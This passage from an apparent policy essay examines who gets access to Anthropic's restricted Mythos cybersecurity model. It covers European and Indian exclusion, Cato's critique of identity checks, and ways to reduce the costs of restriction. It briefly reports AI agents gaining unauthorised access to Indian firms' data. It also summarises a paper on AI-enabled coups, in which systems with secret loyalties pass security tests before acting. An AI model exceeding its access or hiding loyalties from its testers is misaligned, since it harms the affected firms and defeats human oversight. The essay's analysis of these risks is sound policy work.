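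Not everyone who was left out opposed the restriction. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic for limiting the release, according to Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките*, a Bulgarian report. Joachim Nagel, who heads the German central bank, wanted access extended to all institutions to keep competition even and prevent misuse.

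The delay became more awkward in July, when the ECB told banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase and three other American banks. A German bank therefore had the same deadline as the European arm of JPMorganChase, which had been in Glasswing since its launch.

Even an organisation that gets access can lose it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the US directive of 12 June, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview, but the EU agency ENISA lost access. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after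 Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Competition between developers had therefore softened the loss. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) warns that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee a country the best models in a crisis, and suggests that middle-sized powers coordinate with one another instead.

India waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In April three of its payment companies, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm, asked for access to test their own systems, according to Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*. The national payments body wanted it too. Some of the obstacles came from India's own rules. The central bank requires payment companies to keep transaction data only in India, but Mythos ran on servers in the United States. NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By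 Anthropic's Mythos* explains that this made tests on local data difficult.

In July the Indian government was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and its top IT official called American export limits a hurdle (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). By November CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, had access, but it ran only small tests because it didn't want to send sensitive government data to servers it couldn't control (The Indian Express, *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*). Letting CERT-In run a model on its own computers would solve that problem, whereas vetting more users would not.

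The best evidence that India lost little is its work with other models in the meantime. CERT-In set up a "war room" that used them to look for flaws. The same IT official said existing models could handle 60% to 70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). By November, the other models CERT-In was testing had 80% to 85% of Mythos's capability, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi report *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*.

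Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, and they measure different things. A model that can do 70% of the tests may miss the ones that would have found the worst flaws. If the figures are roughly right, they weaken the case for the restriction as well as the complaint about it, because attackers can use many of the same substitutes.

India also benefits when Glasswing members fix widely used software, but they are unlikely to inspect software that only India's payment networks use.

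Countries outside the programme can still face the model's risks. The Indian Express relays a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. It also reports that AI agents belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data. Neither report shows that wider access to the model would have prevented the activity it describes, but a government could understandably resent being told to wait for access on safety grounds.

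Access may not be the main thing poorer countries lack. Johnson Asiama, governor of the Bank of Ghana, listed gaps in regulation, cybersecurity, infrastructure and finance when he spoke to the IMF in October (MyJoyOnline's *Africa risks falling further behind without urgent action on AI* (2026)). Access to Anthropic's models would not close these gaps. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) puts more weight on who gets early warning. A developer can tell a national agency what a new model can do and which software to patch first without handing over the model.

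### Firms that gain from restrictions

A company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do and advertise that access. The day after the Indian software firm Data Ingenious announced that it had been given access to Mythos 5.2, its chief executive wrote that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers". The Tech Portal notes that the company hadn't yet said what it had run.

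Four Comcast employees make the general case in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They argue that when a developer doesn't explain its choices, a rejected company can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. They also doubt that any one developer knows enough about power grids, phone networks and banks to choose well. (Comcast runs a large communications network, so it would gain if such networks moved up the list.)

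The Comcast paper's model for a better system is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Before this practice took hold, some researchers published flaws at once and some companies denied that the flaws existed. The paper calls for similar public rules for early access, covering who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who enforces the terms.

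Anthropic's October rules cover eligibility in some detail, but companies can't see how Anthropic ranks industries. The comparison with disclosure is also limited, because a researcher who reports a flaw gives away information, while a developer that gives a water company access has to supply an expensive product and supervise its use. The paper accepts that somebody has to pay for this and suggests that governments may have to help.

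Developers may also gain from persuading governments that AI is dangerous. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let AI companies form a "safety cartel". He believes many of the companies' worries are genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums, and cheaper open models threaten their income. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices, though she also thinks the American companies have real safety concerns.

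A warning can be true even if whoever gives it has a commercial motive, but it helps to look at who would bear the cost if a government or company acted on it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave up sales, although the publicity probably had some value. When an American company urges limits on Chinese models, the cost falls on its rivals, so its warning needs much more independent checking. Expensive vetting rules can also put competitors at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it, because a start-up can't spread the cost over as many customers as OpenAI can.

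### The case against broad identity checks

In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a case against broad know-your-customer rules for AI. It breaks the argument for such rules into eight premises and disputes all but the first.

| Premise | Cato's objection |
|---|---|
| Americans are generally free to do business and keep what records they like | None |
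| Some transactions carry a higher risk of crime | Regulators can't separate risky cyber work from routine work, so they will cover too much |
| Other ways to reduce that risk are missing or inadequate | Nobody has properly tested tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice |
| Reducing the risk requires knowing more about customers | Banks collect huge amounts of information, with little sign that it works |
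| Providers can detect the risky transactions precisely | Honest and criminal users send the same prompts, and criminals will lie or go elsewhere |
| Providers won't collect needless information or misuse it | Their records would reveal clients' unpatched flaws and discourage legitimate questions |
| Detection leads to enforcement | Foreign offenders are out of reach, and agencies lack money and staff |
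| Enforcement serves the public | Agencies may pursue start-ups instead of hard cases, which would protect the largest companies |

Cato's main evidence comes from banking. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even for a customer they have known for decades. Cato says that in one year the system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS, or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison leaves out other agencies' investigations and any criminals the system deterred, so it probably makes the rules look worse than they are. Still, it is a fair warning that providers may over-report when they face penalties for missing a suspicious customer but none for reporting an innocent one.

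Criminals also adapted by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, and Congress made that a crime too. The AI equivalent is to spread a task across several accounts or providers, or to run an open model at home, which is cheaper and harder to detect.

Cato's objection about identical prompts is weaker, because a provider can use information from outside the conversation to tell a hospital's tester from a thief. Cato replies that honest firms will disclose everything and criminals will pretend to. That is true if the provider relies on a form that applicants fill in themselves, but it can also check a public register or call the hospital. The demand to test other measures first also has a practical problem, because a study of tougher penalties could take years and a restricted model's lead may last only months.

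The objection about records is the most serious. A provider's records of what thousands of security teams are testing would show where those teams' systems are weak. A thief who stole them would know where to attack, and the records would exist only because a rule required them. Records can also discourage people from asking questions. If an official might read the question, a journalist who wants to understand how an exploit works may not ask it, or may switch to an open model that no American company monitors.

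Cato accepts identity checks in limited domains, such as when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Glasswing began much like that. OpenAI's programme fits this exception less clearly, because it shuts out fewer defenders by checking the identities of thousands more people. Providers will tend to face a trade-off between giving more people access and sparing people identity checks.

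### Power in few hands

Exclusion also changes how much power people have over one another. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Coups normally need many helpers, and soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. The paper describes three ways in which advanced AI could weaken this protection:

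- Military or government leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. For example, military robots might pass their security tests and then carry out a coup once the army was using them.
- A few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

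Access controls most directly affect exclusive access, because a capability withheld from the public remains available to the developer's staff and anyone they approve. Tight controls can also make a model's secret loyalties harder to find if they keep independent researchers from accessing it.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

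A legislature, a court and an opposition party's technical staff could all be vetted users, so giving them access doesn't require releasing dangerous capabilities to everyone. The argument is therefore stronger against a short list of users controlled by one faction than against vetting itself. Limiting access to such institutions also partly addresses Seth Herd's fear that every additional commander adds another chance of a ruinous order, since a dozen institutions that watch one another pose a much smaller risk than millions of anonymous users.

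The paper's scenario requires more capable systems than those of 2026, and there is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate the danger. No group had a monopoly on strong models that year. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, OpenAI had its own models, and open models were months behind. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly, because each month would then bring more progress.

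Even a small chance of abuse by those with privileged access can outweigh the benefits of a restriction. In the invented example, the restriction is worth $150 million a year after its costs. If abuse would do $1 trillion of damage, a restriction that raised the annual chance of it by more than 0.015 percentage points, or about one in 6,700, would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so it makes more sense to spread access among institutions with competing interests than to argue about the number.

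### Reducing the losses

Restricting fewer activities is probably the best place to start, since it helps people who would never apply for access. In the invented example, the provider could let everyone look for software flaws and restrict only the writing of exploits. If this halved the lost benefit to $200 million but still prevented 90% of the harm that the broader rule prevented, the harm avoided would be $720 million. After subtracting the lost benefit and $250 million for vetting, the restriction would be worth $270 million a year instead of $150 million, even though it would stop fewer attacks. The result depends on how well a classifier can separate the two activities, and a sufficiently detailed description of a flaw already provides much of what is needed to write an exploit.

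Subsidies help those who qualify for access but can't pay for it. OpenAI's $10 million cybersecurity grant programme would cover about 7,700 flaws at the roughly $1,300 per flaw that its Linux project cost. But even Glasswing's partners can't patch flaws as fast as they find them, and a volunteer maintainer has far less time than Microsoft's staff. A free account could leave a volunteer with a long list of problems and no way to fix them, so subsidies should pay for engineers as well as for use of the model. Subsidies can also go further if defenders use cheaper models for broad coverage and save the strongest for the hardest problems, as OpenAI advises in its call for collective cyberdefense.

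For researchers, Harrington and Vermeulen recommend subsidised API access, faster appeals and legal protection for testing in good faith. They also want an independent body to run a researcher access programme, which would stop developers from picking their own critics. This would protect researchers' independence better than discounts alone, because a developer can withdraw a discount from a researcher whose results it dislikes.

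Some people need a different way to prove who they are. European law often defines a researcher by affiliation with a university or similar body, and Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this can exclude people at advocacy groups. A security firm may have done honest work for years but operate in a country where few testers hold an accreditation that Anthropic recognises. Providers could accept evidence more closely tied to the work. An open-source maintainer could show control of a project by adding a code from the provider to its official page. A national emergency team could vouch for a local firm.

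Every extra route to access also gives attackers another way to try to get in. In the earlier invented example, false applications, stolen accounts and resale together let in about 27% of determined attackers. If a new route admitted 5% of those who tried it, the total would rise to about 31%, still below the 35% at which the restriction stops being worthwhile. If it admitted about 11%, the total would reach 35%, and the restriction would stop being worthwhile unless the people admitted through the new route reduced the lost benefit enough to compensate. A provider can limit the danger by starting people who use the new route on a lower tier, or by letting a maintainer scan only the project she has shown she controls.

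Privacy-preserving records address Cato's worry about a stolen map. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leave the records with each customer, so a thief would have to break into many companies instead of one. But each customer needs its own cloud service, so the arrangement helps least the freelance researcher or journalist who might stop asking questions because someone is keeping a record.
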